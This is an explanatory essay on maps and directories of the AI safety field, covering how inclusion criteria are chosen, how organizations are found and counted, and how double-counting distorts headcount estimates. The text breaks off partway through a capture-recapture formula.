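# Visual maps and directories of the AI safety field

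## What maps and directories of AI safety show

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns how to oversee very capable systems, get them to pursue goals people actually hold, and limit the harm when they fail. The technical side includes alignment (getting a system to do what its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network), security, and evaluations (tests of what a system can and will do). The field also includes think tanks, campaign groups, training programs, funders, blogs and podcasts.

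Since 2017, people in AI safety have drawn maps of the field and kept directories of parts of it. On a map, an item's position shows something about it, such as which branch of research a topic belongs to. A directory is a list with fields that a reader can search or filter.

Mapmakers mention newcomers more often than any other readers. In *AISafety.com resources for AI safety*, the mostly volunteer team behind AISafety.com explains that it kept hearing from people who could not find the right courses, communities, jobs or funders. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* starts from a newcomer's own experience of finding countless organizations and many kinds of work, but no single overview. One cause, as *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) points out, is that researchers spread their ideas over many media to exchange them quickly, which makes it hard for young researchers to see what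 exists.

According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public platform for funding AI safety, donors can find most opportunities only through insider networks, private emails and Slack channels. Each new funder has to work out from scratch what there is to fund, and must write to an organization to learn whether it still needs money. Robertson (2026), in *New AI safety funding newsletter*, reports complaints from people running projects that it is a pain to keep track of funders and their application windows.

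Researchers want to know which problems their colleagues are working on and how those problems connect. Richard Mallah's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) was an early attempt to show this. Mallah wanted to give the field "a comprehensive map and reference set", and he invited AI researchers to look for places where their work overlapped with safety work.

A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic needs a list of open problems, while a donor needs a list of organizations that are short of money, and neither gets much from the other's list.

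### What an entry stands for

An entry on a map or in a directory may be an organization, a funder, a program, a research topic or a single paper. Most of what a reader can learn depends on which of these the maker chose.

Mallah's landscape is the standard example of a map of research topics. It splits the field into five branches (foundations, verification, validation, security and control) and repeatedly divides these into narrower topics. For example, "computational deference" falls under control, "corrigibility" falls under computational deference, and "interruptability" falls under corrigibility. Corrigibility concerns systems that let people correct them or switch them off.

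Each entry on a map of organizations represents a person or group doing some kind of work. *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) presents the AISafety.com map as an overview of the key organizations, programs and projects, with an area for each of 16 categories. An entry can belong to more than one category. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is listed under both "Capabilities research" and "Empirical research". "Map of organizations" is a slightly loose name, since the entries also include blogs, podcasts, a career guide and AISafety.com itself, but nearly every entry is something a person could join, read, fund or write to.

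A directory is useful to readers who already know what they want to do. AISafety.com's *Funding* directory gives each funder a short description, a type (fund, grant program, incubator, venture capitalist and so on) and a field for whether it is accepting applications. On 19 March 2026, 26 of its 61 entries were listed as accepting applications. A filter makes those entries easier to find than a drawing could. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, publishes a funder directory that also distinguishes between applying for a grant, donating and applying for a job.

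*Researching Alignment Research* is the example of the remaining product, a map of papers placed by computation. Each entry is an article. A program puts articles with similar text close together, and a further calculation sorts them into five groups. In the forum version, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the makers hoped the analysis would help funding agencies and new researchers orient themselves. No editor places individual articles, but people choose which ones to include, and articles with similar vocabulary can have different purposes.

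It is hard to convert one of these products into another, say by looking up which organization works on each topic, because research agendas don't match up one-to-one with organizations. A research agenda is a line of research with shared aims or methods, usually spread over several papers and groups. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, which explains how a small team compiles a yearly survey of technical work, calls the relation between agendas, papers and organizations "messy many-to-many". Several organizations can work on the same agenda while each also pursues others.

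Agendas also differ in how much anyone directs them. The team puts Anthropic's "Circuits" work, which it considers very coherent, at one end and "iterative alignment" at the other. Iterative alignment is a huge body of work with no leader, and in the team's view the people doing it don't see it as an agenda. The 2025 survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, arranges about 70 agendas in a tree, so it belongs with the topic maps, but it also links people to agendas. Its entry for "Pragmatic interpretability", an agenda that applies lightweight interpretability tools to concrete safety problems, lists ten names, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His inclusion doesn't mean that the agenda belongs to Anthropic or that it is Anthropic's only one.

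### One organization, four ways

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, makes grants and organizes events, published Mallah's landscape but has no entry in it, because the tree's entries are topics. FLI appears instead as a source. Mallah borrowed heavily from its earlier document on research priorities, from two technical agendas of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, and from a review of concrete safety problems by Amodei and colleagues. The clickable nodes in the interactive version, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*, are also topics. The tree covers the research that Mallah thought relevant in January 2017, but not whom FLI employs, what it campaigns for or how to get a grant from it.

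As of 25 March 2026, FLI has three entries on the AISafety.com map. One covers the whole institute, under "Advocacy", "Governance" and "Funding", and the others cover its fellowships, under "Funding", and its podcast, under "Podcast". A newcomer can get a decent one-sentence answer to what FLI is, but would count it three times if they used the entries to find out how many organizations exist. The map is also of little use to a researcher, because "Governance" describes a kind of work and not the questions anyone at the institute is working on.

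The map is also not much use to an applicant. Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* page says the institute will take no applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders the program, and gives no date for a return. The map's entry describes the doctoral and postdoctoral awards on offer but doesn't mention the pause. The announcement may well be more recent than the entry, but the entry has no field for application windows, so an applicant would have to check the institute's site anyway.

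The funding directory does have that field, and in March 2026 it had two entries for FLI. One listed the institute itself as a fund that was not accepting applications. The other listed its Digital Media Accelerator, which supports people who make online content about AI, as a grant program accepting applications on a rolling basis. Someone seeking funding for a video series who read only the institute's entry would have missed the open program. The fellowships had no entry of their own and were mentioned only in the institute's description. The podcast and the policy campaigns were not included, which makes sense because neither offers money to applicants.

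Anthropic is one of the field's central companies, but its name appears in the same directory only in the description of the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund for AI startups that it set up with the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. A reader who knew the field only through this directory would take Anthropic for a minor investor.

The computed map can include FLI's publications, but not FLI itself as an institution. If the collection included Mallah's landscape, for instance, that tree of well over a hundred topics would become a single point near other texts that use similar words. The point could help a researcher find related reading, but it would not show a donor that FLI gives grants, or even that the document is itself a map of the field.

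All of this holds only for particular dates. Each description of FLI above comes from a snapshot, which is the state of a map or dataset on one date. Readers tend to notice when a funding entry is out of date because its deadline has passed, but an outdated topic tree is harder to spot. Mallah called the field young and wrote that most of the techniques he listed were still exploratory and that many topics were probably not yet known.

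### From 2017 to 2026

Mallah last edited version 0.41 of his topic landscape on 2 January 2017, as input for the Beneficial AI 2017 conference. The computed map followed in June 2022. AISafety.world went online in the spring of 2023. Its announcement, *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, offered a "reasonably comprehensive" list of organizations, people and resources, drawn from a spreadsheet on which anyone could suggest corrections. *Interactive AI Governance Map* (McDoodles, 2024) introduced a companion map on 12 March 2024 for AI governance, the part of the field concerned with laws, policies and institutions. Robertson announced the redrawn AISafety.com map on 15 April 2025. In the spring of 2026, a contractor for MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, spent several weeks trying to find every organization in the field and determine or estimate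 its headcount and annual spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes the result as a snapshot taken just before a large influx of new funding. The contractor left publication of the findings to MATS.

These maps and directories cover different kinds of entry, but their makers had much the same jobs to do. They had to decide what counts as, for example, an AI safety organization before they could search for any. Then they had to lay out what they found as a tree, a set of regions, a searchable list or a computed scatter of points. After publication, somebody has to update the entries as programs pause and funders close. Somebody also has to check the whole product against the field, preferably with help from people who know parts of it well.

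In practice the jobs overlap, but they generally follow this order: decide, find, lay out, maintain, check. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety drafted its list of agendas from the previous year's list, the team's own expertise and a first batch of papers, and split and merged many agendas as the work went on. The team then asked ten friends in the field to read the draft and, after editing it, asked 50 technical researchers to look over the parts they knew best.

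## Deciding what belongs on the map

AI Safety World's *Criteria for inclusion* lists four conditions an entry must meet to appear on the original AISafety.world map. One of the entry's goals must be to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning a risk that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. It must have produced at least one output toward that goal, such as a research paper, a media publication or an infrastructure project. It must still be active, and the map's editors must expect more outputs from it.

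New teams can get an exception, and separate rules cover individuals and organizations that might appear twice. The page takes a minute to read, but applying its conditions takes longer because each one requires judgment and excludes something that some reader would have liked to find.

### What each condition keeps out

The goal condition excludes most groups that work on AI ethics. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe AI ethics as a separate movement focused on bias, transparency, power and inequality. The donors and organizations their chapter mainly covers worry more about biological weapons, cyberwarfare and rogue AI systems.

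The two communities overlap, though. People in either may work on privacy, manipulation, misinformation or independent auditing, and Campos and Schiff warn that their broad descriptions mischaracterize many individuals and organizations. A firm that audits AI models for deceptive behavior might run the same tests whether it fears consumer fraud or human extinction, but an editor applying the goal condition would list it in only one of those cases, probably based on a sentence on the firm's website. Despite this drawback, the condition is worth having because without it the map would have to include much of computer science and law.

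The editors also wrote "a goal" rather than "the goal", so a company can qualify even if it spends most of its money on something else.

The output condition excludes groups that have a name, a website and a plan but have not done anything yet. It also excludes groups whose outputs have nothing to do with the goal. But it puts groups at a disadvantage if their work leaves no public trace. An editor can check a weekly blog but not a small group's private briefings to ministers, even though the briefings may have done more to reduce risk.

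Requiring that entries be active keeps newcomers from writing to organizations that have closed. Requiring that they also be expected to produce more work is stricter, because it excludes anything finished. That makes sense for organizations but much less for resources, since a good career guide can be useful for years even if nobody expects its author to write another. Editors must also predict who will produce more, often with little evidence, because a small group between grants can look much like one that is closing.

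The exception covers new entries that focus explicitly on existential risk from AI and whose founders have a good record of getting things done. The editors had training programs particularly in mind, because a program's first output is often large and early visibility helps it attract applicants. Listing a program only after its first participants graduated would be too late to help it recruit them.

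Editors can recognize a good record most easily when they already know the founders. Law for AI Safety, a team of mostly European lawyers and policy specialists, shows how hard it can be to judge a group by its record. According to Manifund's *FOIs about AI existential and catastrophic risks*, a funding appeal from mid-2026, the group wanted €10,000 to €20,000 to send freedom of information requests to several EU governments, asking what they know and have done about catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Its goal was clear, but it had not yet registered as an organization, and its one product was a draft request, which it was revising after comments from the Future of Life Institute. Its members had also spoken at a conference in the European Parliament.

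An unsent draft is probably not an output. Whether the exception applies depends on whether the members' individual records count or only the team's. The members have impressive careers in law, government and advocacy, but they had completed very little as a team. An editor could defend either answer, and one who had met the founders at a conference would presumably lean toward applying the exception.

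The editors generally group people with their organization or research agenda, but sometimes list them separately. They said they had not settled how notable an unaffiliated person must be to be listed, and warned that an organization's entry might later replace a person's. An organization gets a single entry if it does almost nothing except run a training program or a media channel, but can have two if it has other notable activities.

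### The criteria and the 2026 map

It is unclear whether any of this applies to the redrawn AISafety.com map. The criteria are undated and mention only aisafety.world. Robertson gave no criteria when he announced the new map and did not say whether the old ones still held. He described its contents as "key organizations, programs, and projects", which sounds looser, and the new map's title no longer includes the word "Existential".

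So an entry that fails the old criteria is not a mistake. Comparing the map with those criteria shows how much the team would have to rewrite them to describe the map as it stood on 25 March 2026.

The clearest mismatch is in the category "Capabilities research", which covers companies and groups that make AI systems more powerful. Every entry there except xAI and DeepSeek has a second label for safety-relevant research. The map gives xAI's mission as advancing "our collective understanding of the universe" and describes DeepSeek as a Chinese lab that develops and releases language models. Neither description mentions safety, so on that evidence both fail the goal condition.

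There is good reason to list these developers anyway, because much of the field's work concerns what the leading ones are building. Applying the goal condition to them would include only those that talk about safety, though a worried reader has more need to see the others. Developers need a different test, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. For its dataset of AI companies, the research institute considers developers for whom training their own models is a core business priority. It has no formal criteria, but it gives priority to companies whose models are near the frontier or that are among the most commercially significant. A reader can apply that test without guessing the motives of a developer such as xAI.

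Metaculus and ChinaTalk raise a different problem. Metaculus is a forecasting platform that covers many subjects, including AI safety. ChinaTalk covers China, technology and US-China relations, and its description on the map does not mention AI. Someone working on AI policy might well read ChinaTalk every week. It belongs on the map because it is useful to people in the field, but the old criteria have no condition for usefulness. Such a condition would need a limit, or it would also admit general publications such as *The Economist*.

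One possible limit is to list only the part of an organization that is relevant to AI safety. AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice started in 2017 to track people, organizations and products in AI safety, applies a similar limit to people. When an organization deals with global catastrophic risks in general, or is a company building artificial general intelligence (AGI), Rice tries to add only the people there who work on AI safety, and adds everyone if he can't tell who does. The AISafety.com map does something close to this with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. It has separate entries for the job board, an article on AI risk, the podcast and a video channel, but none for the organization itself.

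Paul Christiano's blog is on the map even though it fails both the activity condition and the expectation of more outputs. Its description reads "No longer active but the archive is high quality." Two more of the map's 19 individual blogs come with similar warnings: *Cold Takes* last had a post in 2024, and Victoria Krakovna last posted about AI in 2023. The map has a graveyard for discontinued projects, but an archive that people still read is a poor fit for it because, unlike a closed training program, the archive is still useful.

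The map describes Legal Safety Lab as using legal advocacy in Europe to address risks from "frontier technologies". That phrase could cover gene editing as well as AI, which leaves some doubt about the group's goal, but it is harder to decide what counts as its output. A court filing or published legal opinion seems as good as a research paper, because a reader can open it and see what the group did. A meeting with a regulator gives the reader nothing to check. The description names no case or publication, so an editor would have to look for one. The three examples in the old criteria come from research, media and infrastructure, and they are little help in judging lawyers, lobbyists or funders.

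The redrawn map also contains the kind of overlap that the old rule on individuals covered. Dylan Hadfield-Menell has an entry, and so does the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, which his entry says he runs. Under the old criteria, his entry would be a candidate for removal. John Wentworth, whom the map describes as an independent researcher, has no organization that could be listed in his place.

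All of this would matter less if readers could find the current criteria beside the map. A reader of the announcement asked whether the team had left out the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism on purpose. Robertson replied that it had not, and he added the center, which was already in the site's funding directory, to the map. The reader could find out whether the omission was deliberate only by asking, and most people who notice a gap won't ask.

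### Claims and technical scope

Other compilers have drawn the boundary quite differently. For *AI Civil Society Database*, Lucy Bernholz and Brenna Blake of Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab looked for groups that say they build or study tools for making AI "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" or "ethical". They did most of the research between July and November 2023, using news articles and the websites of organizations and funders. Anyone who wants a copy of the spreadsheet has to email them.

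The rule suits the questions they had. They suspected that a small, closely connected group of people was behind hundreds of new organizations with such aims, and that an unusual number of these organizations were hybrids. Bernholz (2023), in *Philanthropy and Digital Civil Society*, describes a hybrid as a single name attached to a nonprofit, a commercial enterprise and partnerships with research institutes. She suggests that businesses may use this arrangement to benefit from the "halo" of a nonprofit by stressing safety or responsibility.

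Someone studying that suspicion can use insincere claims as data, so a test of sincerity would remove the cases they need. For a newcomer looking for somewhere to work, the same openness is a drawback, because a company can easily claim to be responsible and the four adjectives cover everything from extinction to hiring software. Bernholz and Blake also had to make choices the main rule doesn't cover, such as how to treat websites in other languages, China and Russia, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible and funds much of the field. They documented those choices more fully than most mapmakers do, in a "Decision Rules" column of the spreadsheet.

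The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has a narrower scope than the Stanford database. It covers "technical AGI safety", where AGI means an AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. The team leaves out much that it considers relevant to the overall risk, including misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights and general tests of capabilities. It also leaves out work close to policy, such as technical standards and secure data centers. The review uses only public information, mostly papers and blog posts, and with a few exceptions only from the year that ended on 30 November 2025.

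Because the review lists research agendas, its team never has to decide whether an organization as a whole belongs. The review can include a single technical paper from a think tank and none of its other work. The team also keeps a separate list of agendas and organizations that are active but, as far as it knows, published no technical safety work that year. The AISafety.world conditions don't allow for that distinction, because an entry there either meets the output condition or fails it.

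The table applies all three rules to three organizations. ControlAI is a nonprofit that develops policy and campaigns to keep people in control of AI. GENIA is a Brazilian company that Bernholz gives as an example of an unusual legal form. Except for the two entries that Bernholz names, the verdicts are based on a literal reading of the rules, and the compilers might decide differently.

| Organization | AISafety.world criteria | Stanford database | Shallow Review 2025 |
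|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In: alignment is a stated focus, with published research | In: Bernholz names it | In, through agendas such as Circuits |
| ControlAI | In: it has published proposals for surviving superintelligence | Probably out: it develops policy, not tools | Out: policy is beyond the scope |
| GENIA | Out, unless reducing existential risk is one of its goals | In: Bernholz names it | Out, unless it published technical AGI safety work that year |

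Anthropic qualifies under every rule because it builds models, publishes safety research and often talks about safety. The rule determines whether ControlAI or GENIA is included. The AISafety.com map, which lists ControlAI but not GENIA, differs from the Stanford database because their compilers were looking for different things.

### Strict or generous

A couple of blog posts can be enough to get a person listed on AI Watch. Rice worried that with the bar this low, he might not keep up with everyone who qualified, or the list would feel diluted. Neither had happened when he wrote, and he thought good tagging would make the list feel less diluted.

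The AISafety.com team redesigned its homepage to send people to the pages most relevant to them. *New homepage for AI safety resources* concedes that the previous version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". The redesign is some evidence against using inclusion criteria to control clutter, since a filter or a better layout can help overwhelmed readers without deleting anything.

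Upkeep is the stronger argument for strictness. Somebody has to keep checking each entry for as long as it stays on the map, and people who start small projects don't always announce when they stop. If the rule is generous and nobody checks that projects are still active, the map will slowly fill with inactive sites, and a newcomer who finds three dead links in a row may reasonably stop trying the others.

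A strict inclusion rule does harm that is hard to see, because the excluded work doesn't appear on the map. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety says that it tries to include early-stage work that is hard to describe but generally fails, and that it mostly captures work one could already write a paper about. It warns readers not to treat an omission as strong evidence against a paper or a researcher. Readers will draw that inference anyway, especially from a map that claims to show the key organizations. This is most likely to hurt groups that are new, work in a language the editors don't read, or come from a profession with few connections to the field. Requiring a track record makes this worse, because evidence of one tends to circulate among people who already know each other.

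Mistaken inclusions are also easier to correct than omissions. A visitor who finds a dead site can report it, but only someone who already knows about a missing organization will notice its absence. For a map that mainly serves newcomers, this favors adding organizations readily and applying stricter standards for keeping them. Someone estimating the size of the field should want strict standards for adding them too, since counting every aspiring project with a website would inflate the total.

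One database can serve both newcomers and people counting organizations if it records how well each entry fits. Failure First's *AI Safety Map (AISafety.com)* is a page in a small directory of safety organizations that does this. Each entry in the directory has a grade for confidence that it is within scope, another for confidence in its data, and a date of last verification. The AISafety.com map has a low scope grade, because it is a resource that does no safety work of its own, and a high data grade. Someone counting organizations could exclude every entry with a low scope grade, while a newcomer could use the full list.

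### A rule that editors could use

For a map like AISafety.com's, a written rule might run as follows.

1. List an organization, program or resource if it publicly states that reducing catastrophic or existential risk from AI is one of its aims. Save a link to the statement.
2. Require one output toward that aim that a reader can verify, such as a paper, a court filing, a grant or a completed course.
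3. Give a new team without an output a provisional entry for 12 months if it names the people involved and the first thing it will produce. Do not require a track record.
4. Remove an entry after 12 months without any sign of work toward the aim. Finished works and archives may stay, with a label, while they remain useful.
5. List AI developers under a separate test: their models are near the frontier, or they are among the most commercially significant. State beside the category that a listing does not imply safety work.
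6. For a body or publication with a wider subject, list the part that deals with AI safety. If no such part exists, list the whole only when an editor can write down which readers need it and why.
7. Give each organization one entry, plus one for any program or channel that people apply to or follow separately. List a person only if no listed group covers the same work.
8. Record the date and the reason for each decision, including refusals, and publish the rule beside the map.

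The 12-month periods are a judgment call. A shorter period would remove closed groups sooner, but it would also remove groups that are only between grants. The word "catastrophic" deliberately loosens the old goal condition, because many groups that plan for disasters short of extinction do the same work as groups focused on extinction.

Under this rule, xAI and DeepSeek qualify as developers and don't need a safety goal. Metaculus qualifies through its AI forecasts, preferably with a direct link to them. For ChinaTalk, an editor needs to write a sentence about readers who work on AI policy between the United States and China, which doesn't seem hard. Christiano's blog stays, labeled as an archive. Legal Safety Lab stays if somebody can find both a filing or publication and a statement that its concerns include catastrophic risk from AI.

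Law for AI Safety gets a provisional entry. Its promised output is its first freedom of information request, and if it hasn't sent one after a year, the entry is removed. Hadfield-Menell's entry is merged into his group's, and Wentworth keeps his own.

The firm that audits models for deception remains the hardest case. If it never mentions catastrophic risk, the rule excludes it, even if every safety team buys its reports. An editor could stretch the provision for wider subjects to cover it, and probably should if people in the field rely on its work. A written reason matters most in a case like this, because the next auditing firm to apply will want to know why the first one was included.

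## Finding organizations and counting them once

Mapmakers find candidate organizations by asking readers for suggestions, searching the web themselves, or having software collect links for a language model to sort. Most combine these methods, and each misses different organizations.

### Asking readers

Asking for suggestions is the easiest way to find organizations. *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* invited them through a Google form, a Discord channel and the map's spreadsheet. Robertson invited them for the 2025 map through a feedback form and the comments under his announcement. Sometimes a suggestion shows that a category is missing. When McDoodles announced the governance map, one commenter wrote that it would soon need a section for grassroots advocacy, and gave PauseAI as an example.

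Mapping AI, a site about people and organizations in US AI policy, lets anyone familiar with the field add or correct entries. It also scores people's stances, timelines and views of the risk, and gives more weight to what they submit about themselves than to what others say about them. That seems right for opinions, but it would be a poor way to collect staff numbers, because an organization seeking funding has a reason to overstate its size.

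Most suggestions come from people who have already seen the map, so mapmakers usually start from existing lists. McDoodles built the governance map on the earlier AI safety map, a spreadsheet of funders and research by Damin Curtis. Starting from older lists saves weeks of work but also repeats their omissions.

### Searching by hand

The contractor who tried to count the whole field for MATS in the spring of 2026 relied almost entirely on public information. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* says MATS would probably publish a formal report later in the year. None seems to have appeared by early December, so the totals for organizations, staff and spending are not public. The notes are the contractor's impressions rather than findings from the dataset, but they give a good idea of what this kind of search involves.

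The contractor found many websites with no active organization behind them. People had apparently started them enthusiastically and then abandoned them, leaving a statement about the importance of the problem, a call to action and an email address. The example in the notes was Legal Safety Lab, though the contractor had since heard that it might be doing some work quietly. The Alliance for Secure AI Action had a staff of nine, published regularly and launched a six-figure advertising campaign in 2025, even though it looked like a more polished version of these abandoned projects.

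Safe Superintelligence, the company founded by Ilya Sutskever, caused the opposite problem. It had raised $3 billion in two years and had an estimated 50 employees, but its public output seemed to be only a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. The contractor suspected that a squatter owned the domain and checked two other channels before accepting that the site was genuine. Anyone who estimated size from websites would have ranked these three organizations inaccurately.

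A searcher's contacts also affect which organizations they find. The contractor had never heard of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group with 34 employees and probably more than $20 million a year, because it is part of Washington circles that the contractor didn't follow.

The fullest public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. One FTE is one full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

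*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* didn't explain how McAleese had found the organizations, so readers asked. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy, he said he had used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, and had then visited the organizations' websites himself. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and each group's published work, and called the final figure "an intuitive guess".

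Readers quickly pointed out gaps. One was surprised not to see Good Ancestors, Pour Demain or the Centre for Future Generations, and McAleese replied that he had never come across them. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley said that the technical list was missing many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety groups, and that some American "responsible AI" initiatives might belong too. Another asked why the non-technical list included Google DeepMind but not other leading AI companies with governance teams. Nobody mentioned Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is also missing from the published table and whose 34 employees would add 7% to the non-technical total.

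These comments probably explain why two versions of that total circulate. The post first gave 45 non-technical organizations with 489 FTEs, and its text now gives 49 with 500. McAleese had promised to add the three missing organizations and more AI companies. He had also offered to lower his figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence after someone who works there said perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs were relevant. Four extra organizations and a lower figure for Leverhulme could easily produce a net gain of only 11 FTEs. But the table under the text still has the old 45 rows, which add up to 489, and the post doesn't list the changes.

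The technical list has a smaller problem of the same kind. A reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the remaining row lists 30. The text now gives totals of 70 organizations and 629 FTEs. The table has 69 rows that add up to 629 FTEs, but its total row still shows 70 organizations and 645 FTEs.

The staff numbers are less accurate than the list of names. McAleese estimated that CHAI had 10 technical staff, but the CHAI reader put the number at about 18. He gave Google DeepMind's safety team 30 people, and another commenter thought it had more than 40. His figure for Leverhulme was too high. Such errors may partly cancel out in a total, but they make the figure for any one organization unreliable.

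McAleese gave each organization its 2025 headcount for every year since its founding, so he counts 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010. He agreed with a reader who thought the resulting total of about 50 people for 2015 was too high. If the early totals are too high, the estimate of 21% annual growth in technical staff is probably too low.

Another reader pointed out that McAleese kept revising his counts upward. In 2022 he had put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and the new version put it above 100. The reader reasoned that if each new search finds people who had already been working for years, the current count may also be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese attributed part of the revision to newly found organizations and the rest to his simpler assumption about past staffing. That weakens the reader's calculation, but there is still good reason to expect the next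 search to find groups that already existed in 2025.

### Scraping and filtering

The yearly survey of technical work was at first compiled by hand. Once it had about 300 links for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research built software to collect web pages, extract details such as titles, and make a first guess at which links were relevant and which research agenda each belonged to.

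The software collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. It also collected all posts on the Alignment Forum, posts about AI on the related forum LessWrong, and the links in four newsletters and blogs. The team added conference pages and whatever it had noticed on Twitter during the year.

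This produced about 3,300 candidate links. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety puts the number included at about 700 in one place and about 800 in another, possibly because the team added many links by hand after the scrape. Either way, the team kept fewer than one candidate in four and sorted those into about 70 agendas.

The team gave the language model one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but its filtering still had systematic omissions. The team therefore made the filter lenient, manually reviewed everything that passed, and reclassified the links. It also tried automated clustering, which "wasn't very good".

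The manual pass could fix wrong labels and remove irrelevant links, but it could recover a relevant paper that even the lenient filter had rejected only if someone on the team knew of it. A quick way to estimate how many papers were lost is to read a random sample of the rejected links. If 2,500 links were rejected and four in a sample of 100 belonged on the map, the filter would have lost roughly 100 papers. Newer models may miss fewer relevant papers than those of 2025, but a mapmaker would still need a sample like this to know.

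A language model can also add things that don't exist. A reader familiar with AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, reported that all three outputs in its entry had working links but invented titles. The entry also listed a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder for a web address. The reader supplied three real papers and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. Software could have caught all of these errors by comparing each title with the page it links to, which requires no judgment about relevance.

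The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The team says this is because it "looked harder and the field has grown". It estimates that the field grows around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to about 360. If publications grow about as fast as the field, most of the increase in 2025 came from looking harder, mainly with the new scraper, so the three totals are a poor measure of the field's growth.

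Scraping works well for finding research because researchers publish. It would do badly at finding campaign groups or funders, and it reveals little about what an organization does between papers. For most agendas with no public output that year, the team partly filled this gap by asking someone involved whether it had missed any work.

### Counting once

Even a complete list of organizations can give a wrong total for the people working at them. While working on the MATS count, the contractor kept seeing Nick Fitz listed in senior positions, at Lucid Computing, Seldon Labs, Andon Labs and Workshop Labs. He had funded many safety organizations over the years, and funders often end up with leadership or advisory roles. Adding up the team pages would have counted him four times. It would also have missed the contractor, who worked on AI safety for weeks without appearing on any organization's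 staff list.

Rice's *AI Watch* lists 167 people who have held positions at two or more organizations, led by Paul Christiano with nine. Together they account for 424 listings, so counting each listing as a separate person would overstate the total by 257. Many of these listings are successive jobs. Dario Amodei's five, for example, include Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Dates would separate the two cases, but 5,819 of the database's 7,982 positions have no known end date. A blank may mean that the person still holds the position or that nobody has checked. Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, is among the 167. The data were last updated in May 2023, so they are now more useful as a history of who worked where than as a headcount.

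It is harder to avoid double-counting money than people. The contractor gave the example of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which acts much like a fiscal sponsor, an organization that handles funds and paperwork for other groups. BERI helps the large funder Coefficient Giving administer grants, manages research expenses for 26 groups and pays living stipends to some researchers. If a funder sends $100,000 through BERI to a university group, all three might report it as spending, and adding their budgets would count it as $300,000. Counting only the final spending on salaries, computing or rent avoids this, but public accounts don't always show where that spending happens.

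BERI also supports work on existential risks that have nothing to do with AI, so it is unclear how much of its budget to include. The same question came up with Non-Trivial, which helps young people start research projects on biosecurity, climate, global health and AI. AI's estimated share of its money and effort is 10% to 25%. A fraction is the best available answer for staff and spending, although the contractor found it odd to say that the field includes 20% of an organization. With a staff of ten, Non-Trivial would contribute 1 to 2.5 FTEs. It should appear once in the count of organizations, with a note that only part of its work concerns AI.

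A change of legal form can split one group into two. In September 2023, the research nonprofit Ought spun off Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, as a separate company. Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit and transferred most of its staff there. Both organizations still exist, so listing both is correct, but giving each the headcount Ought had in early 2023 would count most of that team twice.

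McAleese's two lists also overlap. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the UK AI Security Institute appear in both, so the 69 technical and 45 non-technical rows cover 108 organizations rather than 114. The overlap needn't inflate the staff total, because each list is meant to count only the staff relevant to it.

Papers get counted twice too. In the Shallow Review's list of 57 outputs on red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), Anthropic's auditing tool Petri and a paper on whether models could act as insider threats each appear twice. Both are also listed under Anthropic, because the review deliberately lets work appear in several places. Adding up the numbers beside each agenda would therefore give more papers than the review contains.

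Some disagreements remain after duplicates are removed. McAleese's table gives China's AI Safety and Development Association 10 FTEs, while the contractor describes it as a network with no staff and almost no budget. McAleese presumably counted people employed by the network's member institutions. The gap is much larger for iterative alignment, the ordinary work of adjusting a model's behavior through training. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs do this "in some sense", mostly at the big AI companies. McAleese's technical list has 85 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Arb and McAleese disagree about which jobs count as safety work, and better data on who works where would not settle that.

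### Estimating what two lists missed

Two lists of the same field can give a rough idea of how many organizations are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. If half of the second batch has marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish.

For organizations, let one list have *a* entries, the other *b*, and let *m* entries appear on both. If the lists are independent, the second should contain the same share of the first list as it does of the whole field. That share is *m*/*a* in one case and *b*/*N* in the other, where *N* is the unknown total. Setting them equal gives

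*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*.

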